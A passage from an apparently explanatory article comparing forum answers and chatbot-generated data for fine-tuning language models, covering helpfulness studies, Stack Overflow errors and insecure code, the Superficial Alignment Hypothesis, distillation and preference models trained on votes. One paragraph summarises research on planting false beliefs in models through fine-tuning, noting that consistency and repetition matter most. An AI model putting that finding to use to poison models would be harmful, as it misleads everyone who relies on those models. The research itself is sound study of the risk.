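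This calculation only works if the same judges apply the same standards in both evaluations, and they didn't. The preference model was trained on judgments from people who followed the detailed criteria, so WebGPT was well suited to the first evaluation and perhaps less so to the second. The demonstrators had also written for readers who could see their references, and their answers might have done worse without the references. Neither evaluation directly compared demonstrations with Reddit answers.

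Nakano and colleagues considered the Reddit comparison the less meaningful of the two. The answers still differed in style after the references were removed, and the team had told judges not to follow links in Reddit answers, which may have made those answers look worse. ELI5's users want original, simple explanations, but the researchers did not ask judges to reward these qualities. Many ELI5 questions also get only a few low-effort replies, so the highest-voted one may have had little competition.

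WebGPT's lead over its demonstrators also depended on picking one of 64 answers to each question. Judges preferred the selected answers 68% of the time over those from a model trained only on the demonstrations. On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. The test counts "I have no comment" as true, so an answer can be true without giving the user any information.

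### ChatGPT and the answers of web users

After ChatGPT's release, Guo, Zhang and colleagues built a much larger collection called HC3, described in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023). Its English part has 24,322 questions, with 58,546 human answers and 26,903 from ChatGPT. Nearly nine in ten of the human answers came from ELI5, and some of the others were Wikipedia passages, even though the paper's title refers to human experts.

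The researchers asked eight volunteers, all frequent ChatGPT users, to imagine they had asked a question and choose the more helpful of two answers. They used about 30 questions from each source and assigned two to five volunteers to each.

| Source of the human answers | ChatGPT more helpful | Average words, human | Average words, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's ELI5 | 59% | 134 | 195 |
| WikiQA, a set of factual questions | 72% | 35 | 132 |
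| Wikipedia on computer science | 71% | 229 | 208 |
| Medical consultations | 23% | 93 | 210 |
| Finance questions | 60% | 202 | 226 |
| All | 57% | 143 | 198 |

Length doesn't explain these results. ChatGPT's medical answers were more than twice as long as the human ones and usually lost, while its computer science answers were shorter than Wikipedia's and usually won. Guo and colleagues thought volunteers might have preferred the human medical answers because they were more direct. ChatGPT also did poorly on medicine in the Chinese part of the collection, where it won 30% of the medical comparisons and 54% of all comparisons.

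With about 30 questions per source, ChatGPT's 59% on ELI5 is barely distinguishable from an even split. The volunteers could probably also tell which answer was ChatGPT's, since the same group picked it correctly from a pair 90% of the time in a separate test. The helpfulness test didn't measure whether the answers were true, but volunteers who browsed the collection noticed that ChatGPT's answers to legal questions sometimes included made-up laws.

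Guo and colleagues found ChatGPT's financial suggestions more concrete and specific than the human ones. Kahl, Buz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Cannot (Yet) Match the Specificity and Simplicity of Online Finance Communities*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Reddit. They trained 7-billion-parameter models, some already chat assistants, on highly rated answers from 15 finance subreddits. Afterward, the assistants gave simpler and more specific answers. The two studies used different human answers, and the smaller models were probably weaker than ChatGPT. Still, forum users may have an advantage when a question needs one concrete suggestion in plain language.

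### Doctors on Reddit and doctors at work

The best-known comparison uses questions from r/AskDocs, a subreddit where doctors volunteer to answer medical questions and moderators verify their credentials. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 195 questions that a physician had answered there in October 2022. They put the same questions to ChatGPT, then had three health professionals compare each pair of answers without knowing who had written them.

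The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. But the physicians, who were answering strangers for free, wrote an average of 52 words, while ChatGPT wrote 211. When the researchers looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' replies, the evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer 62% of the time. Some of its advantage therefore probably came from effort rather than medical knowledge. The evaluators also co-wrote the study, which could have influenced their ratings.

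In one published example, someone had hit their head on a metal bar while running and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. They asked whether they needed to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs and advised going straight to an emergency room if any of them developed within 24 hours. ChatGPT recommended a medical evaluation in any case, explained that symptoms of concussion can appear later, listed eight warning signs of its own, and suggested rest.

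The three measures give different results for this pair of answers:

- **Preference:** All three evaluators chose ChatGPT's answer.
- **Completeness:** Neither list covers everything. The physician left out seizures, slurred speech and clear fluid from the nose or ears. ChatGPT left out vision problems, weak limbs and neck stiffness, although this patient already had a sore neck.
- **Correctness:** Nobody rated it separately. The nearest measure is the quality of the information, for which the evaluators gave the physician 4.67 out of 5 and ChatGPT 4.33.

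Empathy may explain why the evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer, which scored 4.67 for it, while the physician's scored 2.33. The two answers also disagree about whether the patient should see a doctor before any new symptoms appear, and the scores don't show which advice was right. A training set built from the preferred answers would include ChatGPT's, even though the evaluators thought the physician's information was slightly better.

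*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* describes a replication in which a large online sample also rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality and empathy. But participants gave higher empathy ratings to answers they believed a physician had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. If judges can guess the source, their ratings may therefore partly reflect their opinion of chatbots.

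Doctors did much better when answering was their job. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions that health professionals, nearly all physicians, had sent to the drug information center of Hannover Medical School in 2023. Physicians and pharmacists at the center draft each answer, and a senior physician approves it. Three evaluators with one to 23 years of experience compared these answers with ChatGPT's without knowing the source. All three preferred the center's answers overall, rated their information higher and found factual errors in them less often.

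These doctors had time to research an answer and a colleague to review it, which is much closer to the conditions of a human demonstration. The contrast with r/AskDocs fits the hint from WebGPT that people write better answers when someone pays them to take care. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the center's questions came from professionals and concerned complicated drug treatments. Another limitation is that Krichevsky and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which was already outdated when their study appeared.

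### ChatGPT on Stack Overflow

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, both checked ChatGPT's answers for errors and asked people which answers they preferred. They chose 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow, balanced between popular and obscure ones, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers labeled the answers sentence by sentence, checking for errors against the accepted answers, official documentation and other websites.

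They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. They judged 65% comprehensive, meaning that the answer addressed every part of the question and gave a complete solution. Since 52% and 65% add up to 117%, at least 17% of the answers must have been both comprehensive and wrong about something.

In one example, someone asked why the file upload area on a web page wasn't working. ChatGPT took this to be a problem with the act of uploading and offered several irrelevant solutions, such as setting the file path. The person who answered found the actual fault and suggested adding an identifier to the upload field in the page's code.

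The 52% figure comes from strict grading, in which one misused term was enough to make an answer incorrect. There is no comparable figure for the accepted human answers, because the researchers didn't label them in the same way. Those answers are also an imperfect standard. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), human judges who saw only the text agreed with Stack Overflow's choice of best answer 66% of the time.

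Twelve programmers, most of them students, then had 20 minutes to compare human and ChatGPT answers to up to eight questions. They could run the code and search the web, but not look at Stack Overflow. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time. They rated the human answers much higher for correctness (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's), but rated both about equally for comprehensiveness.

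The programmers still failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases. That is only moderately above the roughly 63% expected if they had chosen at random, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. In interviews, several participants said its thorough, polite, textbook-like answers had persuaded them, including one who said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

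The programmers preferred the human answers, while the health professionals in the r/AskDocs study preferred ChatGPT's. One likely reason is that an accepted Stack Overflow answer is often longer and more careful than a doctor's 52-word reply on Reddit. Another is that programmers can test code by running it, but nobody can test advice about a head injury by reading it. Preference is probably a better guide to correctness when the judges can find out that an answer is wrong.

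### How far the old error rates still hold

The 52% error rate comes from GPT-3.5, and later models have improved greatly, so it does not describe the chatbots of 2026. On *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), a test of short factual questions about programming, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 50.7%, o3 scores 62.1% and GPT-5 scores 67.2%. The questions don't come from Stack Overflow, so these scores show that models are improving but not how often they make errors in everyday programming help. Nobody appears to have repeated the original sentence-by-sentence check on a current model.

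The newest evidence from r/AskDocs is more direct. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) collected the 50 most recent questions on the forum as of June 3, 2025, the most upvoted reply to each from a user tagged as a physician, and answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four medical practitioners rated every answer on ten qualities, with separate ratings for accuracy and completeness.

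For both of these qualities, more than 90% of each model's ratings were positive. The physicians' replies received at least 45% negative ratings on nine of the ten qualities and did significantly worse than the models' answers on everything except references. The models therefore led on more than preference and polite phrasing. But the evaluators compared each answer with an ideal expert reply, which is a harsh standard for a volunteer's comment, and Cornelisse and colleagues did not intend the Reddit replies to represent what physicians can do.

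*When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) had people compare accepted Stack Overflow answers with answers from one of four models. The 363 questions were about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips. The judges found the model's answer more readable 58.3% of the time and the human answer 35.1% of the time, with ties in the rest. Only one person judged each question, and readable code can still be wrong.

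The age of a question also affects how well a model does. In Kabir and colleagues' sample, GPT-3.5 made errors on 47% of the questions posted before ChatGPT's release and 58% of those posted after. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar pattern in Stack Overflow questions about whole software projects. GPT-4o's average score fell from 6.97 to 5.97 on questions posted after its training data ended, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 6.59 to 5.44. The two models themselves judged the answers, however, and the newer questions may simply be harder.

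A more important explanation is that the models were trained on many of the older threads. If so, some of a model's success on old Stack Overflow questions comes from answers that the site's users wrote, and the two sources being compared aren't independent. A teacher model wouldn't have this help with questions about software released last month.

### Outdated answers on Stack Overflow

Forum answers also have faults that a reader may not notice. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched the site's records up to August 2017 for comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They excluded threads in which the question or an answer used the same word, since these might be discussing old software. The search found 52,177 answers with matching comments. They checked 669 of these by hand and found that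 the method was right about 75% of the time.

Readers flagged 58.4% of the 52,177 answers within 24 hours of posting, so most were probably out of date from the start. Others had been correct once, and some still worked for people with an older version of the software. Users eventually updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers.

The outdated answers the study found make up about 0.2% of the 23 million on Stack Overflow at the time. The study doesn't show what share of all answers is out of date, because its search could only catch those where a reader had noticed the problem and used one of four expressions in a comment. Because the warnings are in the comments, a training set that includes only the answers omits them.

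### Insecure code from people and models

Code can do what the person wanted and still be dangerous. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Chen, Fischer and colleagues examined Java code from Stack Overflow that used security functions. They kept snippets that appeared more than once in similar form and checked them by hand against a list of known mistakes. One such mistake is accepting any certificate a website presents, which makes the connection work but lets an impostor pose as the site.

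Of the 1,429 relevant answers, 644 (45%) contained insecure code. The rate was 70% among the 505 answers about SSL/TLS, which protects connections to websites. Accepted answers were no safer, with 239 of 536 insecure, and insecure answers had higher average vote scores than secure ones. These rates apply to repeated pieces of Java security code, not to Stack Overflow as a whole. They matter because people reuse such code, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found insecure snippets from the site in 196,403 Android apps.

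In *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) put questions from the same collection to GPT-3.5. They could analyze only code that compiled, which left 108 pairs of snippets. CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, found 302 vulnerabilities in the Stack Overflow snippets and 248 in ChatGPT's. But 83 of the human snippets and 87 of ChatGPT's had at least one, so the model did not produce safe code more often. The difference in vulnerabilities per snippet was not significant in a paired test.

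The two sources tended to make different mistakes:

| Weakness | Stack Overflow | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or risky encryption methods | 122 | 95 |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 20 | 36 |
| Failure to release resources after use | 29 | 37 |
| Badly seeded random numbers | 16 | 0 |
| Loops that never end | 0 | 8 |

Only a quarter of the distinct vulnerabilities occurred in both sources. The human answers dated from 2008 to 2017, so some may have followed advice that was sound at the time. ChatGPT had later knowledge to draw on but still often used weak encryption.

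Studies comparing machine-generated code with other human-written code don't settle which is safer. Egli and Balebako (2026) reviewed this research in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* and found contradictory results. They attributed much of the disagreement to unequal tests. One study compared more than 500,000 code samples, but the models worked from a description and outline taken from the finished human code, so their task differed from the programmers'. Another used the same instructions for human and machine on 72 tasks, but one person wrote all the human code. A developer choosing training examples has better reason to check the security of each piece of code than to trust either source.

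## Whether fine-tuning passes on knowledge or only style

A model fine-tuned on a Stack Overflow answer containing insecure code might start to write the same insecure code, or it might only pick up the habit of explaining code step by step. Much of the dispute about sources depends on which happens. If fine-tuning teaches only style, a small set of well-written answers from any source is enough, and a factual mistake in one will do little harm. If it also teaches facts and skills, errors in the source matter much more, and answers from an expert or a strong teacher model may be worth their price.

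### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. This means choosing among the kinds of writing the model has already seen, such as patient explanations rather than sarcastic replies. If the hypothesis is right, they reasoned, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a model.

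On a strong reading, fine-tuning adds no knowledge or skill, so performance on any task should stop improving after a few examples. On a weak reading, pretraining supplies most of what an assistant needs and a few examples bring out much of it, but more training can still help. The wording allows both readings, partly because Zhou and colleagues never defined "sufficiently". *MetaAI*'s author conceded in the comments that Zhou and colleagues might have been content with a model that responded safely 80% of the time.

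The argument from LIMA's results to the hypothesis has five steps:

1. LIMA learned from only 1,000 examples.
2. Judges often liked its answers at least as much as those of models with far more fine-tuning.
3. LIMA's knowledge and abilities must therefore be close to theirs.
4. A thousand examples can't contain that much knowledge, so nearly all of it came from pretraining.
5. Fine-tuning in general therefore teaches little except format.

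The third step is the weakest, because a judge can prefer an answer that is wrong. The fifth step is also too strong, because an experiment with 1,000 examples can't show what a model would learn from a million.

### How far a few examples go

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that a judge can strongly prefer the much less accurate of two models. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems and the other version solved 46.5%. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to the same problems, using LIMA's own judging instructions. It preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the more accurate model 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o favored the more accurate model on questions that required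 combining two facts, so win rates aren't always this misleading.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained models on increasingly large sets of examples. Errors of format mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but errors of reasoning kept falling. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 5, for instance, doubling the examples would multiply accuracy by $2^{1/5}$, or about 1.15, which would raise a score of 40% to 46%. This steady improvement contradicts the strong reading. It leaves open whether the extra examples taught the models to reason or taught them to apply reasoning they could already do, and Raghavendra and colleagues allowed for both.

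Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blamed much of the disagreement on undefined terms. They proposed measuring how much information a developer has to add to a pretrained model to reach a given score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model, and its length is measured in bits. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the parameters. If a very short program is enough to reach the target score, the model learned nearly everything it needs for the task in pretraining. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the team searched for short ones, which gives an upper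 limit on the minimum length.

The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest of them, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. The last few points can require a far larger program. SmolLM3, a smaller model, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. These results support the weak reading and are evidence against the strong one.

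Conduct seems to be the easiest thing to teach with a few examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much of an assistant's behavior a base model could acquire by changing only its final layer, which converts its internal calculations into a choice of words. This was enough for safe and non-toxic answers but not for mathematics or TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues objected that a change doesn't have to be in the final layer to be superficial, and found more compact ways to improve mathematics scores.

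A few hundred good forum posts may be enough to train an assistant for ordinary conversation, since the posts need to show the right manner and the base model can supply most of the content. A subject such as statistics, where the last few percentage points of accuracy matter, will probably require many more examples.

### The false promise of imitation

The best-known evidence on pseudo-data comes from 2023, when many groups were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, did the same with models of up to 13 billion parameters. Their broad training set had roughly 100,000 ChatGPT outputs from conversations users shared online, Discord chat groups and the HC3 collection.

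About 70 crowd workers compared the resulting models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The team then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. For comparison, the team trained other copies on 6,000 similar questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated from ten examples.

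| Model | Before imitation | After broad ChatGPT outputs | After similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Fine-tuning on the broad outputs lowered the scores, while the much smaller targeted set closed more than half of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also wrote one 13% of the time before training and 81% afterward. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt contained a list 83% of the time. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on an older one, an imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

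The drop in the scores may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. Natural Questions counts exact matches with a short reference answer, so a chatty paragraph can fail even if it contains the right name. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training conflicted with the tests in this way. The gains from the targeted set also don't prove that the models learned new facts. Six thousand questions can't have covered much of the test, so the models more likely learned to answer briefly from what they already knew.

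For machine-generated conversations, the study suggests that a developer can cheaply copy a teacher model's manner, including its caution. The imitation models produced less toxic text as training continued. But a weak base model won't become knowledgeable this way, and the team found that using a larger base model helped much more than adding ChatGPT outputs. If the same holds for forum data, training on a thousand answers by statisticians may make a model sound like a statistician without teaching it much statistics.

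### Filtering out what the teacher knows

In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) reasoned from the 2023 study that if students can't absorb a teacher's knowledge, that knowledge is only noise in the training answers, and a developer should try to suppress it.

Their method, CoDIT, uses two versions of the teacher: the base model and the finished assistant. Both assign a probability to every possible next token $v$, given the prompt $x$ and the answer so far, $y_{<i}$. The method scores each token by the difference

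$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{post}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log P_{\text{pre}}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where "post" is the assistant and "pre" is the base model. It then writes the token with the highest score. Tokens that both versions favor score low, and tokens that became more likely during the assistant's training score high. To prevent nonsense, the method considers only tokens whose probability under the assistant is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the most likely token's.

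Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. For the first word, the assistant gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.6, so its score is ln(0.5/0.6), or −0.18. For "The", the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so the score is 1.39. "Bonjour", at 0.001 and 0.00001, would score 4.61, but the assistant's probability for it is below the threshold of 0.05 ($\alpha$ times the assistant's highest probability, 0.5). The method therefore picks "The". After "The capital of France is", the assistant may give "Paris" a probability of 0.95. No other word can then pass the threshold, so the method picks "Paris" even though the base model also predicts it. In practice, the method changes the wording where several continuations are acceptable and leaves many facts unchanged.

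The team used three teacher models to generate answers to 250,333 prompts from chatbot users, then trained three student models on each set of answers. On WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, CoDIT's answers made better training data than the teacher's ordinary answers in all nine teacher-student pairings. With Gemma 3 27B as its teacher, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.1 when trained on CoDIT's answers and 48.3 when trained on the ordinary ones. CoDIT was ahead in eight pairings on AlpacaEval with the correction for length, but in only five on MT-Bench. Removing training prompts that resembled the test prompts did not change the ranking of the datasets.

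Another model rated CoDIT's answers about as highly as the ordinary ones, so the students apparently benefited from something other than better answers. But models judged all of these tests, and they may simply give higher scores to the features that CoDIT exaggerates, which are the ones that distinguish an assistant from a base model. The reported tests also don't measure whether the students' factual accuracy changed.

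The results suggest that a teacher's best answer isn't always the most useful one for training. Developers can apply the method only if they have both the teacher and its base version, which rules out most commercial models. It doesn't work for forum answers because people wrote them, so there is no base version to subtract, and developers have to separate style from content by editing or rewriting.

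### Facts the model did not know

Correct training answers can also do harm if they contain facts the model has never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a base version of Google's PaLM 2 thousands of factual questions, each with ten different sets of sample questions. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts from a public database and tested it on other questions.

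The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it began to hallucinate, giving false answers to questions it could previously answer. The team summarized the effect in a formula for accuracy in percent:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the number of training examples, and each $N$ is the number of examples of that kind that the model has learned to answer. For a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%, when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. If training continues until it has learned the unknown facts too, accuracy falls to 36.4%. Stopping early prevented most of the drop in accuracy, and so did removing the unknown facts.

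Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in newer models. A small Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy on facts it had known fell by about 15 points from its peak. With 15,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca's training set, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it started.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it forget facts it already knew. The main cause seems to be interference between facts about similar things. In tests by Kaplan and colleagues, learning that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. A common explanation, which Gudibande and colleagues repeated, is that unfamiliar answers teach a model to guess,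 but guessing should have increased in both cases. Kaplan's team cut the forgetting from 15 points to about 2 by penalizing the model for departing from an earlier copy's output probabilities, and the model still learned the new facts.

Another remedy is to change the training answers so that they contain only knowledge the base model already has, as Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did in *Stick to What You Know*. Their most effective version kept only claims that the base model could recall consistently. This reduced false statements by two small models and largely preserved their other abilities.

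The remedy would suit pseudo-data, because a strong teacher model's output constantly includes things a smaller student model hasn't learned. It would damage many forum answers, which are valuable for their obscure details. In the invented post about Fernpad, it would remove the advice to delete index.db and leave general suggestions that the model could have produced without fine-tuning.

A developer who wants an assistant to use such details may do better to let it look them up. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended, and asked questions that combined each event with another fact. A version of the model that had already been trained on questions of this kind answered 27% correctly. Fine-tuning it on the events raised this to 55%, while putting the relevant event in the prompt gave 71%.

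The same experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach facts, so it can also teach falsehoods. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes planting false facts in models by fine-tuning them on many machine-written documents. Consistency between the documents and clear repetition of the claim mattered more than how realistic the documents looked or who had supposedly made the claim. The training data were documents rather than prompt-response pairs, but the finding suggests that one mistaken forum post poses a small risk, and that a popular myth repeated in hundreds of threads or a teacher model's misconception repeated in thousands of conversations poses a larger one.

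### What students learn from a teacher's reasoning

By 2026, some developers evidently expected a teacher model's answers to pass on much more than style. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of trying to copy Claude's capabilities by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is more than a hundred times as many outputs as in the 2023 study, but smaller experiments also show real gains.

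In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. That model works through a problem, checks its steps and abandons approaches that fail. Qwen's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Each problem has a definite answer, so the gain can't be due to a judge preferring a confident tone.

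To find out what the student had learned, the team damaged 4,618 correct solutions by another reasoning model in various ways before training on them. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests.

| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| Different solutions, with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
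| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final explanation | 49.5 |

The order of the reasoning mattered more than the accuracy of each step, up to a point. The student model seems to have learned habits, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. These habits are part of its style, but they also make its answers right more often, so style and skill are not entirely separate.

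Researchers disagree about whether such students gain new abilities or only use the ones they had. *LIMO* (2025) argues that a few hundred detailed solutions are enough because the model already learned the mathematics in pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 could reason beyond the limits of its base model. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. In their experiments, learning a teacher's reasoning patterns reliably made students more accurate, but it expanded what they could do only when the teacher's answers also introduced new knowledge.

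This is a strong argument for generating pseudo-data with a teacher that shows its working, at least in mathematics and programming. Forum answers are at a disadvantage because people usually post the solution and leave out the attempts that failed. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, training on final explanations alone left the student worse than no training. Failed attempts do appear in forum questions and comments, but a developer who keeps only the top answer throws them away. The argument is weaker for practical advice, where the mistake is often in a single fact, such as the dose of a medicine, and a student that has learned to check its reasoning may still repeat the wrong dose.

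## Whether upvotes measure helpfulness

Keeping only a forum's top answers, as LIMA and COIG-CQIA do, assumes that the forum's readers know which answers help. When a question has several answers, the votes also show which ones readers preferred, so a developer can train a preference model on these comparisons without paying anyone to make them.

Misleading votes can do more damage in a preference model than in a filter. A filter that relies on them lets some poor answers into the training set, but a preference model that picks up their bias can affect training repeatedly, because the developer uses its scores to choose or reward later answers.

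### How a preference model learns from votes

A preference model is usually a language model with a new final layer. Instead of predicting the next token, this layer outputs a single number, the score $r$ of an answer to a given prompt. For each pair of answers to the same question, the loss is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

where $r_{\text{good}}$ is the score of the preferred answer and $r_{\text{bad}}$ is the score of the other one. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people made, using the same relationship between scores and choices as in the WebGPT calculation.

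Suppose readers of the Fernpad thread upvoted the irritable answer with the working fix more than a polite list of general suggestions. The model first scores the fix at 0.2 and the list at 1.2, so the loss is ln(1 + e¹), or 1.31. If training changes the scores to 1.0 and 0.5, the loss falls to ln(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.47. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69.

The loss formula doesn't include the number of votes, so for the same two scores, a win by 400 votes to 3 produces the same loss as a win by 5 to 4. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand which wins are convincing enough to include. A popular answer can also appear in many pairs, which makes it easy for the model to memorize. Partly for this reason, developers usually train on the data only once, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends to avoid overfitting.

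### Forum votes as practice for human comparisons

Comparisons that people make specifically for training are expensive. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) tested whether a preference model would need fewer of them if it was first trained on public data. The team added a stage of preference training between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on a small set of comparisons.

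| Source | Training pairs | Which text counted as better |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with the higher score, based on upvotes and acceptance |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The page after an editor had undone suspected vandalism |

For Stack Exchange, the score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted the answer. Answers with 7 and 9 upvotes both score 3, so they can't form a pair, while an answer with 30 scores 5. Acceptance adds about as much as doubling the votes, which seems reasonable, since the person who asked may have tried the solution.

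The Reddit pairs came from about 50 subreddits that the team believed had the best data. Some, such as r/askscience, exist to answer questions. Others, such as r/Showerthoughts and r/mildlyinteresting, mostly entertain, so votes there are weak evidence of whether a comment helped anyone.

The team then fine-tuned the models on seven smaller datasets covering human rankings of summaries, commonsense reasoning and ethical judgments. With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra stage significantly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less. Forum votes can therefore replace some human comparisons when a developer has few, though only the summary rankings tested anything close to the helpfulness of an answer.

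The models did better when they were first trained on rough labels instead of rankings. If answer A had beaten answer B, the team trained the model to prefer A labeled "good" to A labeled "bad", and B labeled "bad" to B labeled "good". After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models first trained on labels were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those first trained on rankings. After 5,000 pairs, the gap was about 2 points.

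Askell and colleagues suspected that a model that has learned exactly how one forum ranks posts must unlearn part of that ranking when the next task uses a different one. They tested this with 676 two-letter symbols in a random order. Some models first learned a version of the order with 10 to 640 random swaps, and then all the models learned the original. Models that started with more swaps needed more examples to learn the original, and with enough swaps they did worse than a model with no earlier training. A model that had first learned only which symbols belonged in the top half did about as well as one that had first learned a moderately scrambled order.

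If this explanation also holds for forums, votes are a useful guide to which answers are broadly good, but a developer shouldn't rely on them to rank two decent answers for a different purpose.

Two other experiments also suggest caution. Practice on the preference loss alone transferred poorly, often leaving models worse off than no practice. Askell's team thought that models trained this way tended to learn trivial features such as length. Practice helped consistently only when the models also learned to predict the text of the preferred answers. In the other experiment, the team replaced the less popular Reddit comment in each pair with one from a language model. This worked significantly better for commonsense reasoning and somewhat better for summaries, perhaps because both tests included machine-written text. The benefit evidently didn't depend on readers' choices between two human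 comments. In 2021 it was fairly safe to treat the machine's comment as the worse one, but with current models that label would often be wrong.

### The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset

On Reddit, an early comment has more time to collect votes than a late one. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, from 2023, is designed to correct for this. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits where people ask questions, such as r/askculinary and r/legaladvice. It includes a pair only if the later comment had the higher score despite having less time to collect votes. One line of the documentation reverses this rule, but the introduction and the field for time differences both show that the preferred comment is the later one.

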